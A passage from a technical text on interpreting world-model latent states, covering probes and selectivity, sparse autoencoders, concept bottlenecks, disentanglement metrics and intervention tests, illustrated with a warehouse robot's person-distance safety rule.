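A probe's failure shows only that this kind of probe, with this many labels, did not find the concept. A more flexible probe might find it, as with the angle of LeWM's block, or the labels may use the wrong frame of reference. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations while linear probes did poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly,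 a linear probe might recover a worker's position relative to the robot but not the worker's position on the building's map.

Flexible probes, however, can learn a concept themselves instead of reading it from z. If an encoder merely copied the pixels into z, a large network trained on z could still detect people, but only by becoming an ordinary person detector, and we would learn nothing about the encoder from its score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if a representation loses no information, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it.

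Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the best-performing probe anyway, because a weaker one only underestimates the information present. This is right for the presence claim. But whether the encoder or the probe computes the concept matters even to a safety team that only needs correct answers, because the probe learns its part from the labels, and a few thousand labelled images cover far less of the world than the video that trained the encoder.

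Probe size doesn't always make much difference. When Assran and colleagues replaced the four-layer probe they use to evaluate V-JEPA 2 with a one-layer version, average accuracy on six video tasks fell by only 1.4 points for a smaller encoder and 1.0 for a larger one. But even the one-layer version is much more flexible than a linear probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed the standard check on how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison they built a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. No rule of language connects words to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is then

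accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could easily come from its capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

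To adapt this to the warehouse, the engineers need to label something that appears in both training and test images, as words do. They can use aisles but not episodes, because the random label of a test episode never appears in training. They give each aisle a random yes or no and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If this probe scores well, it can recognise individual aisles, and part of the "person" probe's score may come from having learned which aisles are busy.

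A second control tests for that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Transplants from early steps succeed more often than those from late steps, so a probe could score well just by detecting a step's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the warehouse, the engineers would shuffle the "person" labels among images of the same aisle. Each aisle would keep the same share of "person" labels, so a probe that only detects aisles would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

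Distance needs a different formula because it is a quantity. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values, averages the resulting error over ten repetitions, and reports

1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task).

If a probe misjudges real distances by 0.3 metres on average and shuffled ones by 1.5 metres, the result is 0.8.

Low selectivity does not prove that a probe is bad, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties by prompting the language model, and this method scored 74 per cent on random word tags. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can contain nothing useful for random labels. For example, an encoder that represents each aisle very distinctly would make random aisle labels easy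 for any probe to learn.

High selectivity can mislead too. A probe that detects safety vests instead of people would be selective, because detecting vests doesn't help it predict random labels for aisles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

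### Motion and physics in video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of video. To get exact labels, they simulated a ball rolling across a plain floor. The ball moved at constant velocity in 392 clips, which covered eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each pairing of direction and speed. It accelerated in another 280 clips. They averaged each layer's activations over the clip and fitted mainly linear probes.

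Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes on V-JEPA 2 began to detect physically impossible events in IntPhys, a set of paired clips in which, for instance, an object vanishes in one clip and persists in the other. Accuracy jumped from near chance (50 per cent) to between 85 and 95 per cent, then declined towards the output. The dynamics model in V-JEPA 2's robot version starts from the encoder's output, so an auditor who reports the best layer's score overstates how well a concept can be read from what the dynamics model receives.

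Direction was spread across many latent variables. Each unit responded most strongly to one direction, and the units' preferred directions covered the full circle. To count the dimensions involved, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the part of the activations it relied on, and repeated the process until new probes could no longer read direction. Direction took about 40 to 50 features at the depth where it first became readable and up to 80 near the output. An auditor who checked the latent variables one at a time would not have found one that represented direction, but a linear probe can combine contributions from all of them.

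This redundancy also makes the concept harder to control, since changing what a newly trained probe read required changing dozens of features together. The model also didn't seem to reuse its direction features to separate possible from impossible events, since the features for the two overlapped no more than random sets of the same size would. A physics engine would compute an object's motion once and use it everywhere. An auditor of V-JEPA 2 therefore can't assume that a good readout for "the worker is approaching" describes everything the model computes about approaching workers.

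One ball on an empty floor is also a very easy scene. Linear probes explained 97 per cent of the variance in direction in the ball clips, but at best roughly a third of the variance in an object's velocity on CLEVRER, a set of simulated clips with several moving objects.

Linear probes detected impossible events even less reliably in a harder test. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) probed the same two model families using IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes and more varied violations. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For camera movements such as panning and zooming, the AUC was above 90 per cent in every model. On IntPhys 2 it stayed near 50 per cent at every layer. The type of probe can't explain the contrast with the earlier result, because both teams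 fitted linear probes to averaged activations. Musa and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear probes might still detect the violations. But someone who had seen only the earlier result could have concluded that V-JEPA 2 represents the fact that objects don't vanish, and that conclusion would have depended largely on the choice of test clips.

Comparing several encoders helps to interpret a probe's score. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) fits linear probes for the direction of motion and gets 98.8 for V-JEPA, but also 97.4 for SigLIP, which was trained on still images and captions. Either single frames reveal the direction, or the probe infers it from features that describe each frame separately. In both cases, the 98.8 is not evidence that V-JEPA learned about motion from video training. The results for time direction (whether a clip runs forwards or backwards) are more informative: 80.8 for V-JEPA and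 65.3 for SigLIP. For the warehouse rule, the equivalent comparison would be to run the same probe on an untrained encoder or on raw pixels.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to keep labels out of the probe. The frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2, turns a 16-frame clip into 1,568 vectors, each describing a small patch over two frames. Liu trained a bottleneck that replaces each vector with the nearest of eight learned symbols, and only afterwards compared the symbols across five kinds of action, such as archery and bowling. Liu argues that any link between symbols and actions must come from the encoder, because it is frozen and the bottleneck never sees a label.

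The links are statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less, but they are weak evidence. One symbol dominated all five kinds of action. The symbols carried 0.036 bits of information about whether a clip showed archery or bowling, while telling two equally common categories apart takes one bit. The p-values were also calculated as if patches from the same clip were independent, as Liu acknowledges, although there were only 48 clips. All the archery clips got the dominant symbol, as did about 90 per cent of the bowling clips. With nine or ten clips of each, that is a difference of roughly one clip. Because archery happened outdoors and bowling indoors, even a reliable difference might reflect the scenery rather than the action, and leaving labels out of training doesn't prevent that.

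### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder proposes concepts without labels. It expands the latent state into a much longer list of numbers s, most of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the latent state from them:

s = max(0, Ez + b)

ẑ = Ds + c

In the basic version, training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ),

where m is much larger than the number of latent variables and λ sets the price of using many entries at once. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions in the latent space. People, or a language model, look at the inputs that activate an entry and give it a name. In the warehouse, a dictionary might turn out to have an entry for forklifts and another for reflective strips, which the engineers hadn't thought to look for.

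Most of the evidence on whether these entries beat plain probes comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When they added probes built on sparse autoencoders, the researcher picked them for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The sparse autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when labels were few or unbalanced, and they did worse than a plain linear probe when labels were noisy.

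Tests on changed data matter most for safety. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks, then tested them on altered text, such as translations or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Plain linear probes generally held up better than probes built on dictionary entries. One dictionary entry, labelled as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase. The label fit every example it was based on but was broader than what the entry detected. Removing irrelevant entries from the probes recovered only a small part of the lost performance, so the main problem seems to be relevant entries that detect less than their labels describe.

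Linear probes have a weakness with changed data too, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. The weakness appears when a model packs more concepts into the latent state than the state has dimensions. For example, in a latent state of two numbers, a person might add (1, 0), a forklift (0, 1) and a ladder (−2, 1). The training images include people with forklifts and forklifts with ladders, but never a person with a ladder. A linear probe that answers "person" when the first number exceeds 0.5 is right on every training image.

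When someone climbs a ladder, the latent state is (1, 0) + (−2, 1) = (−1, 1), and the probe outputs "no person". More labels can't fix this error, because (−1, 1) lies halfway between a forklift alone at (0, 1) and a ladder alone at (−2, 1). Any linear probe that correctly outputs "no person" for both must also output it for the person on the ladder.

The information is still there, because no other combination of the three objects produces (−1, 1). Sparse coding can use it by running a separate search for each state to find a few dictionary directions that add up to that state. A sparse autoencoder has to find them in a single pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* illustrates an example in which sparse coding recovered the underlying variables and a sparse autoencoder did not. But sparse coding needs the right dictionary, which nobody has for a warehouse.

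### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Engineers who control the training of the world model can build the names in from the start. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the modern concept bottleneck in 2020. Their network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the wing colour of a bird or bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and computes its final answer only from those. A world model could reserve one latent variable, c, for "a person is within one metre" and train on

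prediction error + λ × (error of c on the labels).

The dynamics would then predict c along with the rest of the state, and the safety rule could refer to c directly. But most of the state would have to stay unnamed, because no list of concepts covers everything in a warehouse.

The main weakness is concept leakage, where a named variable carries information other than its concept. It happens because c is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose the model sets c to 0.99 when a nearby worker is walking away and 0.90 when the worker is approaching. Both count as "yes", so c is never wrong, and the usual penalty rises only from 0.010 to 0.105 for the less confident answer. If the difference helps the dynamics predict where the worker will be, training may well favour it. An engineer who sets c to 0.99 to see what would happen near a worker gets the prediction for one who is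 walking away.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. A model whose only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5" could tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even on images that contained neither a 4 nor a 5.

Rounding c to 0 or 1 before passing it to the dynamics removes this channel, although many rounded concepts together can still encode other things. The unnamed variables may also contain information about people, in which case the dynamics could work without using c. To test for leakage, the engineers can take only the images with a person nearby and train a probe to predict the walking direction from c alone. If the probe has any success, c contains more than the label. Some leakage is harmless. For example, poor light makes any detector less confident, so c also contains some information about the lighting.

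### A probe for people that detects vests

Suppose the engineers have split by episode, used a linear probe and checked its selectivity. Their 10,000 labelled images look like this:

| | Vest | No vest |
|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | 2,000 | 0 |
| No person nearby | 40 | 7,960 |

The 40 images show empty vests on hooks. A probe that detects only vests still classifies 99.6 per cent of all the images correctly. Training may well produce such a probe, because manufacturers make vests bright and uniform so that they stand out, and a penalty on large weights favours the feature that separates the two classes most widely.

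A probe can pass the hook images, which seem the obvious test for this problem, and still be dangerous. For example, a probe might add 1 for a human shape and 1 for a vest, and output "yes" when the total is above 1.5. It would score 100 per cent on the table and correctly reject the empty vests, but miss every visitor in a dark coat. A concept bottleneck trained on the same images could make the same mistake, since its labels are the same. Only images from the empty cell, people without vests, would expose the error.

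Ordinary logs may not include images of people with no vest in view, even on days with visitors, because visitors usually walk beside an escort in a vest. The engineers would do better to stage the scenes by photographing volunteers in the same places with and without a vest, so that the change in the probe's score measures the effect of the vest alone. The volunteers should wear many different clothes, or a retrained probe may learn to recognise a particular coat. A few dozen images are enough to detect a probe that depends heavily on vests.

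Searching existing recordings takes less work but mostly finds the less dangerous errors. Kantamneni and colleagues met a similar problem when telling human writing from AI writing. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and a dictionary entry that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. They later found the same flaw by running a plain linear probe over 2.8 million tokens (words and parts of words) of other text and looking at where it responded most. If the engineers sort their unlabelled images by the probe's score, the hanging vests will appear near the top. The visitors it missed will be near the bottom, among many images of empty aisles. A second sensor, such as a heat camera, could pick them out.

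Once they have such images, the engineers can retrain the probe and test it on visitors who were not in the training images. If it now works, the encoder already represented people without vests, and the earlier probe failed because of its labels. If a flexible probe with plenty of labels still fails, the encoder has probably discarded the information, and the engineers need a different world model.

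Vests are also only the cue they happened to think of. Staff wear hard hats, stand upright and keep to marked lanes too. Each of these four cues can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and a normal day's recordings may contain many examples of only one.

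## Measuring how well a latent variable matches a concept

Suppose the warehouse engineers have trained five encoders and want to know which one best represents the distance to the nearest person. Researchers have proposed many scores for this. Most run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. Some measure whether a readout can recover the distance from the whole latent state, some measure whether a single latent variable carries the distance, and some measure whether that variable carries only the distance, and not also the lighting, for example. A latent state can score 1 on the first kind and 0 on the other two.

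### Scores for the whole latent state

For a yes-or-no concept, the usual score is a probe's accuracy on test images. For a quantity such as distance it is R², the share of the variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Neither score reflects how much the probe had to learn from the labels. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring this by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the latent states. In one version, a probe predicts each batch of labels after training on the earlier batches, and the cost is

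−Σ log₂ P(correct label).

Encoding 1,000 evenly split labels takes 1,000 bits without any prediction. If a probe becomes reliable after 50 labels, the total is about 50 bits. If it needs 800 labels, the total is about 800 bits, even if both probes end up with the same accuracy.

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) measure a similar property, which they call explicitness. They train probes of increasing size and plot the error against the size. Explicitness is 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any other, and it falls as the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its lowest point grows. They tested autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) on pictures of a robot arm with seven ground-truth factors. Increasing the number of latent variables from 10 to 500 raised explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93, although the share of recoverable information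 rose only from 0.99 to 1.0. An auditor who wants a simple readout may therefore prefer a large latent state.

Concepts that occupy part of an image need a score for location. V-JEPA 2 has a separate vector for each patch of the picture, so a probe can mark the patches that show a person. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (patches marked by both probe and labels) / (patches marked by either)

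If a worker covers 40 patches and the probe misses only the three that show an outstretched arm, the IoU is 37/40, or 0.93. That would be excellent in most vision research, but the missed arm may be the part of the worker closest to the robot.

### Scores for single variables

The other scores compare each latent variable zⱼ with each of K ground-truth factors sₖ.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs every factor with a different latent variable, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total correlation:

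MCC = (1/K) × max over pairings of Σₖ |corr(sₖ, z_π(k))|

where π(k) is the variable paired with factor k.

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. The mutual information I(zⱼ; sₖ) is the number of bits that knowing zⱼ provides about sₖ. For each factor, MIG takes the most informative variable and the runner-up:

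MIGₖ = [I(z_best; sₖ) − I(z_second; sₖ)] / H(sₖ)

where H(sₖ) is the entropy of the factor, the most bits that any variable could provide. Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up because rotated variables each contain a fair amount of information about several factors, so the best variable alone would score too well. Separated attribute predictability (SAP) has the same structure, with the R² of a single-variable probe in place of mutual information. Both scores are averages over the factors.

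Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a set of three scores in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Informativeness is how well a probe predicts the factors from all the latent variables. For the other two, let aⱼₖ be the share of the probe's prediction of factor k that depends on variable j. Dividing each row of this table by its sum gives pⱼₖ, which describes how variable j divides its importance among the factors. With L latent variables,

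disentanglement of variable j = 1 + Σₖ pⱼₖ log pⱼₖ / log K

completeness for factor k = 1 + Σⱼ aⱼₖ log aⱼₖ / log L

A latent variable's disentanglement is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. A factor's completeness is 1 if only one variable matters for it.

The interventional robustness score, which Raphael Suter and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires a simulator. The simulator fixes one factor, such as distance, and changes another, such as brightness, to find the largest shift this can cause in the latent variable. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that shift to the largest shift possible when nothing is fixed. Because it uses the largest shift for each fixed value rather than the average, it resembles a safety test more than the other measures do.

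### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

These scores differ widely for the rotated pair from the impossibility theorem, u = (d − b)/√2 and v = (d + b)/√2, where distance d and brightness b are again independent and standard normal. A linear probe can undo the rotation without error, so R² is 1.0. Every correlation between a factor and a latent variable has size 1/√2, so both possible pairings give an MCC of 0.71. Each latent variable alone explains half the variance in distance, so SAP is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Because the variables are normal, the mutual information between distance and each latent variable is −½ log₂(1 − 0.5), or half a bit, so MIG is also 0. The probes for distance and brightness both give u and v weights of equal size, so all the shares are one half, and disentanglement and completeness are both 0.

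| Score | What it measures | Value for u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe R², informativeness | Whether the whole state determines the factors | 1.0 |
| Explicitness | Whether the simplest probe is enough | 1.0 |
| MCC | Whether factors and variables pair off | 0.71 |
| MIG, SAP, completeness | Whether one variable carries each factor | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | Whether each variable carries only one factor | 0 |
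| Interventional robustness | How far other factors can shift a variable | 0.5, if both factors stay within two standard deviations |

The MCC of 0.71 is the lowest score that any rotation of two independent factors can produce, but it is the easiest value to misread because it looks decent. It occurs at 45 degrees, where the factors are mixed most. At any other angle, one of the pairings gives a higher correlation.

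In this example, the score for whether one variable carries a factor and the score for whether it carries nothing else are both 0, but the two scores can differ. Locatello and colleagues note that MIG and SAP do not penalise a variable for capturing several factors. Suppose p is 1 when a person is nearby, l is 1 when the lamps are on, and the two are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One latent variable equals 2p + l, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other is noise. The first variable determines both factors and the second is useless, so MIG is 1, its maximum, while DCI disentanglement is 0. *FAVAE* (2019) found that, with strong compression, one latent variable absorbed every factor and MIG became large, and it excluded such cases from its experiments.

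### What a specification needs

The warehouse rule needs only a correct readout, so the relevant score is the R² of 1.0. An engineer who rejected u and v because their MIG was 0 would discard a latent state from which the verifier could compute distance without error. The variable 2p + l also works for the rule, because it exceeds 1.5 exactly when a person is nearby.

Mixed variables do make the readout more fragile. The correct weights for u and v are both 0.71. Suppose the probe learns 0.6 and 0.8 instead. Its reading is then

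0.6u + 0.8v = 0.99d + 0.14b,

which still has an R² of 0.98. As before, the average distance is four metres and the standard deviation one metre. When a person stands one metre away in a bright aisle (d = −3, b = 2), the reading corresponds to 1.3 metres and the robot keeps its speed. If one variable carried distance and nothing else, the engineers could read that variable alone, and brightness could not affect the result.

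Single-variable scores matter more if the engineers want to change the latent state as well as read it. To simulate a person stepping closer, they would like to lower one variable and leave the others unchanged. In the rotated pair, lowering v brings the person closer but also darkens the aisle.

Eastwood and colleagues show that the DCI scores together can also indicate which kind of identifiability a latent state has. If informativeness and explicitness are 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the latent variables are an invertible linear mixture of the factors. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1 and there are as many variables as factors, each variable is an invertible function of one factor. This second result also requires that a variable has zero importance only when the probe ignores it, which some common measures of importance don't guarantee. They average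 over images, so a variable that helps on some images and hurts on others can get an importance of zero even though the probe uses it.

### The experiment with 14,000 models

By 2018 there were several methods for learning disentangled representations without labels, and each paper tended to report that its own method scored best. Locatello and colleagues tested six of them in the largest comparison of its kind. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses images into latent variables that follow a simple distribution. The researchers trained each method on eight datasets, with six settings for the strength of its main penalty and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 14,400 models with ten latent variables each. The images showed simple shapes, cars, toys and a robot arm, so the experiment tested small image encoders, not world models.

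On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. A published comparison based on a few runs could therefore easily have ranked the methods by chance.

Most of the scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, and on two of its variants, but they agreed only mildly on the other datasets. Interventional robustness often disagreed with the rest, as did modularity, another measure of whether each variable depends on only one factor. In one pair of models that looked about equally disentangled, the first scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). Some of the disagreement came from how the scores are computed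 rather than from what they are meant to measure. Computing most of them involves estimating a table of how strongly each variable relates to each factor, then reducing the table to one number. When Locatello and colleagues kept the second step and changed how they estimated the table, the ranking of the models generally changed.

Locatello and colleagues found that quantities computed from images alone, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores, so they were little help in choosing a model without labels. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one dataset and using them on another. This did at least as well as a random choice in 59.6 per cent of trials when the score stayed the same, and in 52.7 per cent when the score changed too. Even with the same dataset and score, the figure was only 81.9 per cent, because a good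 setting could do badly with a new random seed.

If so much depends on the seed, it may be worth it for the warehouse engineers, who have labels, to train several copies of a world model and use some of the labels to choose between them. They would need fresh labels to score the chosen copy, because the best of 50 copies will look better than it really is on the labels used to select it.

### What newer evaluations have changed

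The metrics also disagree in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), which compares models on rendered 3D shapes. One model leads on DCI and on an older score based on a simple classifier, while another leads on MIG and SAP. With three seeds per model, chance may explain some of the disagreement.

The same metric name can refer to different formulas. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides the gap in MIG by the total mutual information instead of the entropy. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) describes SAP as a comparison between the best single variable and a probe on all the variables. For u and v, that comparison gives R² values of 0.5 and 1.0, a gap of 0.5, whereas the usual SAP is 0. The same paper swaps the definitions of disentanglement and completeness. A score in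 a safety report is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

The most useful recent work examines when the scores themselves are wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) computed latent variables from known factors by formula instead of training encoders. They therefore knew the right answer in each case and could attribute any misleading value to the score.

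Dependence between factors causes much of the trouble. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, most models and scores in the field assume that factors are independent. In a warehouse they rarely are. Let d be the distance to the nearest person and k the distance to the nearest forklift, both standardised. Forklifts have drivers, so suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9. An encoder produces the mixtures

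z₁ = d + k/2

z₂ = k + d/2.

If d and k were independent, the MCC would be 0.89. Their correlation of 0.9 raises it to 0.99, even though the mixing is the same. If a visitor on foot stands one metre from the robot while the nearest forklift is at its average distance, then d = −3, k = 0 and z₁ = −3. An engineer who had fitted a line from z₁ to distance using data from ordinary days would estimate the visitor's distance as about two metres.

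*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) had already warned that MCC can reach its maximum while causally related factors remain mixed. Joshi and colleagues derive how MCC depends on the correlation. For mixtures like z₁ and z₂, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1. For the 45-degree rotation, however, MCC falls from 0.71 towards 0.5 as the correlation rises.

Dependence between factors can also give a good encoder a low score. When Joshi and colleagues gave each factor its own latent variable, MIG still dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. R² did not drop in this way, and they recommend it when factors are correlated.

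Missing factors can go unnoticed too. MCC, as Joshi and colleagues compute it, averages only over the factors that are matched to a latent variable, so an encoder that keeps one factor out of ten scores 1.0. They also prove that DCI disentanglement and completeness approach 1 for an encoder that represents some factors perfectly and drops the rest, if factors that the probe cannot predict get no weight. An encoder with separate variables for the shelves, the lamps and the robot's own position, but nothing about people, could score at or near 1 on all three measures. Only informativeness, or R² for each factor, would reveal the omission.

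World models usually have far more latent variables than an auditor has factors, which makes some scores too high and others too low. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many variables as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the factors were no less mixed. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several variables of its own, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two variables per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though those variables together still determined the factor. A concept like direction of motion in V-JEPA 2, which is spread over dozens of features, would presumably get a low MCC for the same reason.

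A large latent state also makes chance matches more likely. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many latent variables as samples, and consider MCC unreliable once the ratio exceeds a tenth. But the ratio alone seems a poor guide, because in their derivation the chance correlation for m variables and n samples is about √(2 ln m / n), which shrinks as n grows even if the ratio stays the same. With 192 columns of random numbers and 384 images, the best column typically has a correlation of only about 0.15 with distance. With 20 images, it is about 0.6. The engineers may have only 20 images of people kneeling beside the robot, so chance matches are most likely in the most important states. Joshi and colleagues advise also computing every score on a random encoder of the same size, which takes almost no effort.

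Researchers have been slow to change their practice. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine. *Decafs* (2026), a method for learning disentangled representations, still uses DCI, SAP, MIG and the same older classifier score.

### Rejecting bad candidates

No value of any of these scores counts as safe. If distances have a standard deviation of one metre, the earlier R² of 0.98 could result from an error of about 14 centimetres on every image. It could also result from no error on 999 images out of 1,000 and an error of 4.5 metres on the last, which would place a person who is half a metre away at five metres.

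R² also depends on which distances are in the test. If a probe with a typical error of 14 centimetres is tested only on people spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, its R² drops from 0.98 to 0.76 because there is less variance to explain, even though its errors are no larger. Engineers would learn more from the average and largest errors in metres, with errors for people near the one-metre line reported separately.

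The scores also cover only the factors that someone has listed and measured. That list can be complete in a simulator, but nobody has a full list of what varies in a warehouse, even if a laser scanner can supply distances. If "person nearby" is on the list and "safety vest" is not, a latent variable that tracks vests can get a high score for encoding only whether a person is nearby.

The scores are still worth computing, because bad results are much more informative than good ones. A readout that misjudges distance by half a metre on ordinary days should not be used in the rule, and the engineers can detect this in minutes with labels they already have. They can then reserve more laborious tests, such as staging scenes with mannequins or checking long rollouts, for the remaining candidates.

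The engineers should choose a score that fits the intended use, or they will reject the wrong candidates. If the readout may use the whole latent state, they should reject candidates based on the readout's error and ignore MIG, SAP and disentanglement. If the safety case depends on a single latent variable, a low score on one of these three metrics is a reason to investigate, but they should first check whether dependence between the factors has lowered it.

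## Whether the model's predictions use the concept

The probes and scores described so far test a readout on encoded images, but the warehouse robot's verifier applies that readout to predicted states. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the states predicted by the latent dynamics still encode the concept.

A concept can be readable from a model's latent state without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose the latent state contains the distance d to the nearest person twice, as z₁ = d/100 and z₂ = d. The dynamics update z₂ correctly but copy z₁ unchanged from one step to the next. Training penalises this only slightly, because the squared error from a given mistake in distance is ten thousand times smaller in z₁ than in z₂. A linear probe that relies on z₁ is perfect on encoded images, since a larger weight makes up for the scale. Now suppose a worker two metres away walks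 towards the parked robot at one metre per second. After a rollout of 1.5 seconds, z₂ is correctly at 0.5, but the probe still gives two metres, and the verifier approves a fast move.

Two kinds of test can expose this. An intervention test changes or erases the represented concept and measures the effect on the predictions. Here, changing z₁ affects no other prediction, while changing z₂ changes the worker's predicted position. A rollout test leaves the latent state unchanged and compares the predicted state with the one the encoder infers when the real images arrive. Here, the predicted state would give a readout of two metres and the inferred state a readout of half a metre.

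### Shifting a latent state along a probe's direction

The simplest intervention reuses the probe. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, then

z* = z + αw

moves the latent state towards higher values of the concept, and α sets how far. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tried this after probing two of the simulators described earlier, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The game's memory supplied the true positions of the ball and paddle. In Breakout, the best layers gave these R² values:

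| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

A negative R² means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average. The paddle results reveal little about either model, because a probe on raw pixels does just as well. The ball results are more informative. In Pong, linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. But most of this comes from the encoder, the part of IRIS that turns frames into tokens. It already gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the Transformer, which makes the predictions, raises this only to 0.85.

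Zhang then shifted the states in a middle layer of IRIS and measured the change in the predicted probabilities of the next token with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

This is weak evidence. A large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The KL divergence measures only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle but only 0.002 for the ball. By a standard inequality, 0.002 means the probability of any set of next tokens changed by at most about three percentage points. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single direction is a coarse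 intervention and that results from two 2D games may not carry over to 3D environments.

Some intervention tests are circular. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe on layer 5 of VideoMAE, a video encoder, to detect physically impossible events. Adding the probe's weight vector to that layer's activations drove the probability of "impossible" to 1. But the same probe produced that probability, and adding a positive multiple of a linear probe's weights to its input always raises its output. Shifts in layers 6 to 11 could not affect the probe, which takes its input from layer 5, but Alam took their lack of effect as evidence of where the model represents physics.

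It is better to look for the effect in the generated video. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three video generators with 5 to 14 billion parameters and could read speed, direction and gravity from their activations. By adding a probe's direction vector back into the activations, they could make a ball in the generated video roll the other way. Because they intended this change, it is much stronger evidence that the models use the concept. They report it only for rolling direction, so it is unknown whether the models also use the value of gravity that the probes can read.

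### Erasing a concept

The opposite test removes the concept. With latent states centred on zero,

z* = z − (w·z)w

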